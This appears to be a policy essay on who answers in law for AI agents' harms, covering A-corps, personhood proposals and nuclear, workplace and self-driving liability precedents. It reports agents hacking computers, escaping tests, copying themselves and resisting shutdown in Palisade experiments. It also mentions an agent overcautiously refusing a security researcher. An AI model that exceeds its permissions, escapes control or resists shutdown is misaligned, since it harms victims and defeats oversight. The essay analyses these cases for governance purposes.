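Some of these disagreements are about facts. Bullock and Freedman disagree about how auditors would behave in a competitive market. A regulator could investigate that by giving a model with known flaws to several auditors, some paid by developers and some by the government, and comparing how many flaws each group found. It would be easier to find out whether CAISI has enough staff to test every frontier release, and much harder to establish in advance when self-improving AI is likely to arrive.

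Evidence will help less in settling who should have the final say over a model. Anthropic and Encode both take catastrophic risks seriously, but Anthropic wants a judge to decide before the government can block a model, and Encode fears that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Someone who trusts the Commerce Department less than she trusts the companies will prefer Anthropic's approach, even if she agrees with Encode about the size of the risk. She also has to consider future administrations, which would inherit whatever power Congress creates.

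The dispute over state law is partly about facts and partly about values. Researchers could measure what it costs developers to comply with three state laws instead of one federal law. But Jacobs and Maloy want states to be able to choose stricter protection than Congress does, and measuring compliance costs would not settle whether states should have that right.

Democrats will take control of both houses in January, which improves the chances of a stronger bill. But SAFE is the only one of the three main bills with a Republican sponsor, and Trump, who has so far rejected new AI safeguards, could veto any of them. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each house.

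## Whether an AI agent should answer in law for its own acts

The liability bills before Congress target companies and people. Some scholars think the law should also address the agent itself, but they mean three different things by this.

IMDA's case of Alice, whose agent hacked into a cloud provider to get her into a popular class, shows how the proposals differ.

- If agents had legal duties but no rights, the ban on hacking would apply to Alice's agent, and its developer would have to build it to obey. The agent would own nothing, and nobody could sue it.
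- If agents had a limited status like a company's, her agent would act through a legal entity with its own money. The people whose documents it exposed could sue that entity, and a court could seize the money.
- If agents were full legal persons, hers would have rights for its own sake, perhaps including a right to keep running.

### Agents that refuse illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for giving AI agents legal duties without legal rights. It argues that agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. It uses the term "AI henchman" for an agent that would break the law for its user.

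An official who wants to read a rival's private email currently needs a technician willing to break in. The technician may refuse or report him, partly because she could go to prison. That protection disappears if an obedient AI agent can do the work. An agent that follows the law would restore it by refusing to break in.

*Law-Following AI* points out that modern law always addresses its commands to human beings. Even laws that protect animals do so by giving people duties. Software can't go to prison or pay damages, but giving it a legal duty would still set a standard. Developers could train an agent to obey a ban on unauthorised access, and testers could measure whether it does. People can bear the consequences, for example if a regulator refuses to approve an agent that fails the tests.

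Such duties could also help close the gap in vicarious liability that arises when an employer replaces a clerk with an AI agent. If legislators gave the AI agent the clerk's duties and made the employer answer for any breach, a victim would have the same claim against the employer whether the clerk or the AI agent committed the breach.

However, many laws are hard to apply. Some depend on intent and others on what is reasonable, so an agent might have to answer a question in seconds that lawyers disagree about. An overcautious agent might refuse to help a security researcher test her own computer. That is a good reason to start with serious crimes whose limits are fairly clear.

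The harder problem is that an agent may recognise a rule and break it anyway, as one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face apparently did. Placing a legal duty on agents would give engineers a target, but they would still have to solve the technical problem of making agents comply.

### Thin and thick identity

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the law will also need to sanction agents directly. They compare an agent to a shop employee who attacks someone. Suing the employer makes sense if a manager could have prevented the attack, but the employee was best placed to prevent it. Similarly, a developer and a user might both take care and still fail to foresee what an agent does.

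A sanction deters only if it reaches the right target. Suppose Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't change Betty's behaviour. If the twins share all their aims, one can accept the punishment while the other keeps pursuing them, so the law has to treat the twins as a single agent.

AI agents are often much harder to tell apart. In the paper's main example, a user lets an agent improve his home internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the version listed in the log.

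Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity an investigator might want to establish. Thin identity connects an act to the human behind the agent, much as banks must know who their customers are. Thick identity picks out the agent that acted, which they define as a group of AI processes that behave as if they share a stable set of goals, whether or not any of them is conscious. The group might be one conversation, every copy of a model, or several companies' models working together.

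The paper proposes a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", because nobody can reliably read a model's goals from its internal workings.

1. A human sets up an A-corp, and a public registry records her as its owner.
2. She gives an AI system a secret digital key. Anything it signs with the key counts as the A-corp's act.
3. The system can give other AI systems narrower permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100.
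4. Banks and shops check each signature against the registry before they deal with the A-corp.
5. If the A-corp causes harm, the victims can sue it and collect from its assets. It can't avoid liability by arguing that one of its AI systems misused a permission.

The registry provides thin identity. For thick identity, Arbel and colleagues rely on an agent's need for money and computing power to achieve almost any goal. A system that controls an A-corp therefore has reason to share broad powers only with systems that have the same goals. A-corps that share these powers carelessly will tend to lose their assets and close. Those that survive should behave like single agents, even if no official knows how many AI systems they contain.

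This mechanism has a problem, which the paper acknowledges in a footnote. The human owner can withdraw the profits, so an agent whose goals differ from hers may never get to use the money, and a fine would then do little to deter it. The paper suggests that owners might let successful agents spend some of the profits on the agents' own goals. Many owners would be reluctant to fund goals they don't share.

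### Copying, updating and merging an agent

Suppose Alice's assistant acts through an A-corp with $20,000, and the cloud provider's customers win $15,000 in damages.

If the assistant copied itself and shared the key, both copies would act for the same A-corp, so the customers could collect without proving which copy had hacked the provider. A copy without the key could not spend the A-corp's money or sign contracts for it. Arbel and colleagues expect this limit to make escape less attractive, because an escaped copy would struggle to buy computing power. But an escaped copy might break into other computers instead, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

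Deterrence also depends on whether an agent's goals include the survival of its copies. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which some models resisted shutdown more often after being told that the computer held their only copy. They take this as a sign that some models treat copies as a form of survival. Another possible explanation is that the models were reacting to a more dramatic prompt.

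If the developer replaced the assistant's model before the court ruled, the A-corp would still owe the $15,000, just as a company still owes its debts after a manager leaves. It is less certain that the threat of a judgment would deter the model from causing harm. Developers often replace models within months, while lawsuits can take years, so the model that caused the harm may be gone before anyone collects. The threat would influence that model only if its goals included what happens to the A-corp after the model is replaced.

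A formal merger of two A-corps could work like a company merger, in which the new company takes on the debts of both. An informal merger is a bigger problem, because the two A-corps' agents might share memory and goals but keep the money in one A-corp and take the risks through the other. Courts can reverse transfers meant to cheat creditors, but agents can move money much faster than a creditor can sue. The A-corp is therefore more convincing as a way to find a defendant than as a way to deter an agent.

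### Agents that nobody owns

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, consider an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, the victim may find no responsible human to sue.

The paper's model is maritime law. A shipowner may live abroad or hide behind a chain of companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay a claim. This doesn't require anyone to believe that the ship is conscious. A court could similarly seize an AI agent's funds or order its software shut down.

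Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can divide as it finds useful. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, largely to recognise people's obligations to it. Maritime law lets claimants sue a ship itself. A troublesome agent with no owner could be given similar responsibilities without the protections the river has.

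An agent would also need a stable address, meaning a way for people to identify it, contact it and impose consequences on it. A ship is a good target for seizure because it is large and valuable and eventually has to enter port. Stopping one copy of an agent may achieve little because its software can run in many places, so its money and rented servers are better targets.

However, a court may be able to seize the assets an agent holds without making the agent a legal person. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, note that suits against things still trace back to a person. Since software can't own property, even when an agent's owner has died, the money it earned would probably belong to his estate, which the victim could sue. The case for giving agents a new legal status is stronger when nobody can find out who the owner was.

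Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center use medieval English animal law to sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone controls and answers for them. The examples below come from Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026) and from Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*

| | Somebody answers for it | Nobody answers for it |
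|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot that gives businesses wrong legal advice | Fox: an agent that spreads false rumours about a programmer who rejected its code |
| Higher risk | Pit bull: a system that helps prioritise emergency patients | Wolf: an agent that empties a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet |

Weinstock compares AI agents to dogs, foxes and wolves. An owner is responsible for a dog, whether it is harmless or dangerous, so the dog needs no legal status of its own. He wants similar rules for the agents he compares to foxes and wolves. A bank, for example, might refuse any agent without identification naming its owner. He also thinks lawmakers should consider in advance whether AI systems might one day need something like incorporation, so that they could sue or appear in court. Medieval England dealt with wolves by killing them, and a court or regulator that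 could shut down a dangerous agent would likewise not need to give it legal status.

The categories are easy to misapply. Farrar describes the Hugging Face attack as a version of the wolf scenario, but OpenAI owned those agents and ran them on its own computers, so they were more like escaped pit bulls. A company whose agent escapes would benefit from calling it a wolf. Legislators could remove that benefit by making responsibility depend on who released the agent, even if that company later lost control of it.

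### What legislators have proposed and banned

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they caused. The idea was a long-term option on a list that also included compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

In a 2018 open letter, more than 150 experts objected that the proposal overestimated what robots could do and wrongly assumed that nobody could prove liability for the damage. The Commission never proposed such a status, and in 2020 Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality. Today's agents are far more capable than the robots of 2017, so the letter's first objection is much less convincing now. Its point about liability still holds whenever a victim can identify a responsible company.

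The American states of Idaho and Utah have gone further and enacted laws declaring that AI is not a legal person, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an essay in the *California Law Review*. These laws might not prevent an A-corp, because the legal person would be a company with human owners rather than the AI that runs it. Ordinary company law may be a bigger obstacle. Delaware, for example, requires a corporation's directors to be human.

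AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* replies that without personhood it could be harder to hold anyone liable when an agent acts independently and no human was at fault. That is a problem under negligence law, but legislators could also solve it by making developers strictly liable, which would give victims a defendant with more money than the agent.

Argentina is considering the opposite approach. President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill in late May 2026, according to Gestión's *Milei entra en disputa por su defensa en otorgar personalidad jurídica* (2026). It would create "non-human corporations", which AI agents could run without human shareholders. The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that this status would give AI agents an all-purpose key, PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* reports. ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear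 un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) quotes experts who feared the bill would turn the country into a laboratory of "artificial impunity".

*Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that even the most autonomous type of company under the bill would need a human legal representative. It would also need a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. The promoter's liability would reassure the company's first creditors, but it might not help someone the company injured two years later.

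### Empty companies, doubtful deterrence and further rights

Brakel (2026) objects in *Should AIs be people too?* that a firm could set up an AI entity, let it take risks the firm would not take itself, and abandon it when things went wrong. An essay in Undark (2026) calls such evasion "responsibility laundering". If Alice's A-corp had $20,000 and caused $2 million of damage, its victims would recover 1% of their losses from it.

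Arbel and colleagues reply that ordinary companies pose the same risk and that courts can already deal with it. A court can make owners pay personally if they gave the company too little money, mixed its funds with their own or used it for fraud. Someone who told an agent to break the law, or who carelessly built a harmful one, would still be liable.

Even so, the paper's case for limiting owners' liability is weak. Arbel and colleagues argue that the limit would encourage people to register their agents, but they also want registration to become compulsory eventually, when people would no longer need encouragement. They also argue that liability can't deter an owner who had no practical way to prevent the harm. But an owner who had to pay for all of it might run fewer risky agents. They are open to unlimited liability if experience shows a need for it. That change, or compulsory insurance,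 would answer much of Brakel's objection.

Brakel also doubts that taking money from an AI system works like fining a person. *How to Count AIs* replies that a fine can work even if the agent doesn't fear it. Agents already change their plans when a tool is slow or expensive, so they could also take legal costs into account. This is plausible for an agent that manages a business for years and knows what penalties it faces, but less so for one that exists for a few minutes to fix a piece of code. The paper links to an online simulation in which models respond to legal incentives, but no court has yet tested the idea on an agent with its own assets.

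The other worry is that a limited status would lead to political rights. Brakel points out that a developer could copy an AI system millions of times, which would make "one person, one vote" meaningless. Some campaigners already want far more than a company's status for AI. But in a June 2026 poll that Brakel cites, 77% of registered US voters said AI should always remain a tool under human control, while 11% said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood.

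He writes that companies' legal status stops well short of free speech. This is wrong about the United States, where corporations have a constitutional right to spend money on political speech. But correcting the mistake strengthens his case, because American corporations gained that right long after they gained the power to own property and sue. Salib and Goldstein, two of the three scholars who proposed the A-corp, have argued elsewhere that giving AI systems some legal rights would make humans safer. *Consider granting AIs freedom* takes up their idea and suggests rights as broad as self-ownership.

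Leibo and colleagues would answer that a society can impose sanctions on an agent without giving it a vote. Ships have been defendants for centuries and have never gained political rights. A legislature could likewise let people sue an A-corp and forbid it to fund election campaigns, though American courts might strike down the ban.

Full personhood raises the separate moral question of whether an AI system can suffer or has interests that matter for their own sake. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Debatable AI Persons*, considers a compromise for uncertain cases, such as a vote worth 15% of a human's. This would still oppress systems that deserved equality, and large numbers of systems that didn't deserve it could still swing an election. A court can seize an agent's funds without settling the moral question, just as it can arrest a ship, which has no feelings.

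## Why the questions stay open, and how similar ones were closed

Legislators could decide who pays for an AI agent's mistakes without deciding whether the agent is a person. They haven't decided who pays for most mistakes, even though agents have already broken into other companies' computers. The usual explanations are that the parties want different rules, developers hold the evidence, courts decide too few cases, the technology changes too fast, and agents act across borders but liability law mostly doesn't apply across them. But American and British legislators have settled comparable disputes over workplace accidents, nuclear power and self-driving cars, so a good explanation also has to include what is different about agents.

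### Conflicting interests

Each party gains from a different rule. Banks' terms leave customers with the cost of agents' mistakes, while the chief executive of PNC wants developers to pay. Anthropic's draft bill would have required the government to win in court before it could block a model like Anthropic's.

Conflicting interests make a deal on AI agents harder, but they don't rule one out. Employers and workers also had opposing interests a century ago, yet they agreed to replace negligence claims with workers' compensation. *The adoption of workers' compensation in the United States, 1900-1930* attributes that deal to a coalition of workers, employers and insurers who all expected to gain from it.

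But the likely victims of agents are harder to organise. A miner in 1910 knew he might be hurt at work, and a union could bargain for him. The cloud customers in IMDA's hypothetical case had no reason to think about agents until a stranger's agent exposed their documents.

AI developers have also had less need for a deal. According to Tran's *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), American companies were long reluctant to invest in nuclear power because nobody would cover the cost of a disaster. Congress had to offer them some protection if it wanted a nuclear industry. AI companies released agents without waiting for anyone to limit their liability. Their need for a deal could grow as insurers exclude AI from ordinary policies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic losses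 that private insurers can't absorb.

### Evidence that developers hold

California says OpenAI withheld details of its testing incidents, and the AI Agent Index found that most developers publish little about safety. Srinivasan points out that investigators had the same trouble after failures in automated trading and networks of connected devices, because nobody had built in a way to trace what happened. NIST, the US standards agency, made agent identity a research priority in February 2026, but no law yet requires companies to use the resulting standards.

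Secrecy doesn't explain every dispute. When an agent buys a $900 ticket on a $500 budget, the instruction, the price and the payment are all on record, and people still disagree about who should bear the loss. Legislators can also choose a rule that needs less evidence. For example, an injured worker who claims workers' compensation must show that the injury came from the job, but not that the employer was careless. Secrecy explains why victims struggle to win negligence claims better than it explains why legislators have kept negligence as the main rule.

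### Cases that end without a ruling

Courts develop the law by deciding cases, and companies have good reason to settle the ones they expect to lose. Suppose an agent loses $50,000 of one customer's money, and 200 other customers have similar claims. If the first customer wins, the company may have to pay the others $10 million. Paying her $500,000 to settle would be much cheaper, and she would have little reason to refuse. The strongest claims may therefore be the least likely to produce a ruling. Character Technologies and Google settled with Megan Garcia before trial, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

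Many American consumer contracts also send disputes to private arbitrators, whose decisions don't bind courts in later cases and often stay confidential. But arbitration normally applies only to people who agreed to it. A company like Hugging Face, which never accepted terms for the agents that attacked it, could go to court.

Courts have issued several rulings about AI systems, but each one settles little. The Ninth Circuit's decision on Perplexity's shopping agent, for example, depended partly on which computer contacted Amazon's servers. More rulings would help, but it could take dozens to produce a general rule.

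### Slow legislation

Britain's law on self-driving vehicles shows how long careful legislation can take. The Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart began consulting in 2018 and reported in January 2022. Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024, and CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* expects full implementation in the second half of 2027. METR found that the length of the tasks that leading AI models could complete was doubling every four months. At that rate, task length would grow about 500-fold in the three years between the Act's passage and full implementation.

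Yet new technology has repeatedly changed liability law. Gifford (2018), in *Steam Locomotives, Autonomous Vehicles, and Accident Compensation*, argues that such technology explains the most important transformations of American tort law. In Gifford's account, locomotives and factory machines caused far worse injuries than people and animals had, and courts responded by replacing strict liability with negligence, which made it harder for victims to win.

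Legislators can also act before a technology spreads. Congress passed its nuclear liability law in September 1957, three months before the first full-scale American commercial reactor started up. A law doesn't have to describe the technology in detail. California's ban on blaming an AI's autonomy, for example, should still make sense when today's models are obsolete. Rapid change is a poor reason to have no rule, since legislators can respond to it by writing broad duties and letting a regulator update the details.

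### Harm across borders

Tran describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a bribery scandal. He would have had to establish which country's courts and law applied before anyone examined what the chatbot had said. In another example, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's open model. A patient who gets dangerous advice can sue the local company, but the developer's responsibility is unsettled.

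Americans are still arguing about American companies, as in California's suit against OpenAI, so borders can't be the only reason the questions stay open. Borders do make it harder to collect money from a foreign company.

Governments have also cooperated on compensation, though slowly. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, which adds international money to national schemes, dates from 1997 but took effect only in 2015. During the COVID-19 pandemic, international schemes compensated people injured by vaccines without requiring proof of fault, even in countries with weak courts. Tran warns that a publicly funded scheme for AI would risk "socializing losses while leaving profits privatized". The case for using taxpayers' money is weaker for agents than for vaccines, because vaccination protects the public, while most agents earn money for private companies.

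### The Collingridge dilemma after 2026

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge pointed out that a technology is easiest to steer before anyone knows its effects. By the time the effects are clear, too many people depend on the technology to change it easily. Futures Garden's *Collingridge Dilemma* calls these two difficulties the knowledge problem and the power problem.

The knowledge problem is smaller for agents than it was a year ago. The Hugging Face attack led to more than 120 pages of public reports while most organisations were still limiting what agents could do alone. Legislators now know enough to require developers to isolate dangerous tests and report escapes. But what they learn about one model may not apply to the next, so waiting won't necessarily give them the full understanding Collingridge expected to come with time.

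A regulator's power over an agent depends on how the developer distributes its model. The Commerce Department could make Anthropic withdraw two models in June, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. An essay from SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, warns that the chance to ensure responsible use of agents may soon be lost. For open-weight models, it is lost at release. Other models will be hard to withdraw once people depend on them, because a regulator that switches off an agent running a hospital's appointments will also hurt patients.

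Collingridge's remedy was to keep technologies correctable and introduce them in small steps. For agents, this could mean allowing only small payments at first and raising the limit as evidence accumulates. The remedy works only if someone collects the evidence and has the power to lower the limit.

### Workers' compensation

Before workers' compensation, an injured American worker had to prove her employer was negligent. She could still lose if she had been careless, if a fellow worker had caused the accident, or if a court decided she had accepted the danger by taking the job. Many workers received little or nothing, while employers risked an occasional large verdict.

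The economist Fishback explains that the new laws required employers to provide for medical treatment and pay up to roughly two-thirds of lost wages. A worker who missed ten weeks at $900 a week would get at most about $6,000 of the $9,000 she lost, but she would not have to prove fault. In return, she gave up the right to sue her employer. People have called this exchange a grand bargain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Workers' Compensation* (2016). In *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (2000), Fishback and Kantor count 43 states that adopted it between 1911 and 1921.

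Employers passed some of the cost of the bargain on to workers through lower wages. For nonunion coal miners, lower wages fully offset the higher benefits they could expect, but they still gained better insurance against being unable to work.

The bargain also generally shifted towards employers in the decades before 2016, according to a US Labor Department finding reported in WorkCompWriter's *Has the Other Shoe Dropped?* (2016). Florida, for example, limited one disability benefit to 104 weeks until its supreme court struck down the limit. Workers who can't sue depend on legislators to keep benefits adequate, and anyone who gave up the right to sue over an agent's mistakes would run the same risk.

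### The Price-Anderson Act

A reactor accident could cost more than any electricity company owned or any insurer would cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the industry's liability and, in exchange, guaranteed a source of compensation up to that limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains how the act works now.

1. The reactor's owner takes on all liability to the public, and after a severe release of radiation it must give up most of its legal defences.
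2. Each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance.
3. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors pay up to about $158 million for each one, plus a possible 5% surcharge. This brings the total to about $16.3 billion.
4. Above that amount the industry owes nothing more, and Congress decides whether to provide further compensation.

The first layer began paying soon after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, and the insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The last lawsuit did not end until 2003.

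No American accident has reached the second layer, so nobody knows how well it would work. Each owner pays at most $24.7 million per reactor per year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. Critics call the cap a subsidy. The Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, so victims would depend on Congress for the other $42 billion or more.

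*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar system for frontier AI. Developers alone would be liable, up to a cap and regardless of fault, for events that caused or could easily have caused a catastrophe. They would have to buy insurance, and Trout expects insurers to study the risks and inspect developers, as nuclear insurers do with power plants.

The comparison is flawed because Price-Anderson puts liability on the company that runs the reactor and protects the one that built it, whereas Trout would make the AI developer pay. The closest equivalent to the reactor's operator would often be the agent's deployer. Trout argues that deployers can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous. This argument is convincing when an agent escapes from a developer's own tests, but much less so when a hospital connects an agent to its drug pumps without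 any checks.

Another objection is that nuclear technology has central control and physical limits, which software lacks. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) replies that this criticism concerns nuclear weapons, while its own comparison is with civilian nuclear power. But a power station is also large, licensed and in one place, so the reply doesn't fully answer the objection.

### The UK Automated Vehicles Act

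Criminal law has long held drivers responsible for how their cars move. That makes little sense when software is steering and the person in the driving seat has no duty to watch the road. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) describes how the Act moves this responsibility to a company.

Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that answers for how the vehicle drives. The company must be competent, of good repute and financially sound. While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for how it drives. She must still be fit to drive, stay awake and take over if the car signals her to, and her immunity ends if she doesn't take over in time. Insurers pay injured people under an earlier Act of 2018.

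The company must also give regulators the information they need, and it commits a crime if it lies or withholds facts that matter for safety. The government can limit authorisation to certain places and conditions, such as motorways in daylight, and can suspend it. Separate inspectors investigate accidents to find out what went wrong, without assigning blame.

One drawback of this settlement is that the law treats bad driving by software more leniently than bad driving by a person. A human driver can go to prison for dangerous driving, but when an authorised car drives the same way, the Act relies mainly on civil penalties and orders against the company.

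The Act has also done little so far to change who answers for the cars on London's streets. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in September 2026, but every car has a licensed driver who remains legally responsible throughout the journey. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the new permit process for driverless services.

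The Act has not ended the argument about safety either. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly doubts that operators' safety results from American cities will carry over to London's roads. It also wants Transport for London to have the power to license these services. The national government now holds that power, but Transport for London must consent to each permit.

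### What the earlier settlements had that agents lack

| | Workers' compensation | Price-Anderson Act | UK Automated Vehicles Act | General-purpose agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Paid work | Running licensed reactors | Driving in authorised conditions | Almost anything a person can do on a computer |
| Who pays victims | Employer | Reactor owners, up to a cap | Vehicle's insurer | Often disputed |
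| Insurance | Widely available | Compulsory, with an industry pool | Compulsory | Patchy, with new exclusions |
| Bargain | Certain benefits in exchange for the right to sue | A guaranteed fund in exchange for a cap | Immunity for the user, and a legal route to market for companies | None yet |

These questions are hard to settle mostly because agents do so many different things. An insurer can estimate how often cars crash, but the same agent may order lunch and then rewrite a company's payroll software. The possible victims and losses differ so much between tasks that a single insurance premium or liability cap would make little sense.

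Interface tries to adapt the British model by sorting agents into five levels of autonomy. Users would bear most of the liability at the lowest levels, and developers and providers would bear more of it at the highest. Interface acknowledges that vehicles have a narrower scope than agents. British law also requires that people can tell which self-driving feature is on at any moment, whereas an agent may ask before one action and not before the next.

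Interface suggests that responsibility could return to the user when an agent asks her to step in, as it does when an automated car asks its driver to take over. But most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command. If responsibility returned automatically, a company could shift liability to its users by sending them requests that most would wrongly approve.

The conditions are easier to meet for one use at a time. Suppose agents make ten million small payments a year, one in 20,000 goes to the wrong person, and the average loss is $400. The 500 errors would lose $200,000, so a two-cent charge per payment would cover the refunds, before administrative costs and fraud. The activity is narrow, the payment provider is easy to identify, and users could accept a quick refund instead of suing. But nobody has published the reliable error rate that such a scheme needs.

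Testing at frontier laboratories is another narrow activity, and it most resembles nuclear power because there are only a few such laboratories and each runs its own agents on computers it controls. A shared fund could compensate outsiders like Hugging Face while the laboratories argued over fault among themselves. The hardest cases involve ordinary office agents from several suppliers, as in the lunch order that put a guest in hospital.

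A deal would also have to offer something to both developers and victims. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, compares ordinary lawsuits with no-fault compensation and with immunity for companies that accept measures such as outside audits. Immunity might attract developers, but it would leave victims worse off unless it came with a compensation fund. The European Commission's withdrawn liability directive offered help to victims but little to developers, which may be one reason so few in industry supported it.

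### Questions of evidence and questions of value

Better data would narrow several of these disputes. Banks could publish how often agents misdirect payments. Regulators could test whether compulsory records help investigators find the cause of a failure, and insurers could find out how many firms' agents fail at once when a model they share has a fault. London could compare self-driving cars with human drivers on its streets.

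People have to decide how safe is safe enough, because tests can show only whether a car meets a standard that has already been chosen. The British Act aims for cars at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. Parliament could have asked only for cars as safe as the average driver, which would have let them onto the roads sooner, or for cars ten times safer.

The same is true of who bears the risk. Suppose a bank replaces its clerks with agents, and payment errors fall from 1,000 a year to 600, but errors that harm people who aren't its customers rise from 50 to 200. The bank and its customers are better off and the total harm is lower, but outsiders suffer more errors from a service they don't use. Someone who cares only about the total will approve of the change, while someone who thinks people shouldn't bear risks for others' profit may not.

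Compensation narrows this disagreement, because the bank could use its savings to pay the 200 outsiders in full. It works less well for losses that money can't repair, such as a death or the exposure of someone's medical records. It also fails when a disaster costs more than any company or insurer can pay, so a cap on liability is partly a decision about how much of that risk the public should carry.

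The legal theorist George Fletcher proposed that people who impose much more risk on others than they receive in return should be strictly liable, meaning that they pay for the harm even if they were careful. Trout applies this principle to AI. Two motorists endanger each other about equally, so negligence is a fair rule between them. A company with 10,000 agents endangers a pensioner who has none, and because the risk runs mostly one way, strict liability looks fairer. If most people come to use agents of their own, the risks between ordinary users will become more equal and the argument for strict liability between them will weaken. The argument will stay strong against a laboratory testing agents that can break into other people's computers, because hardly anyone else imposes a risk like that.
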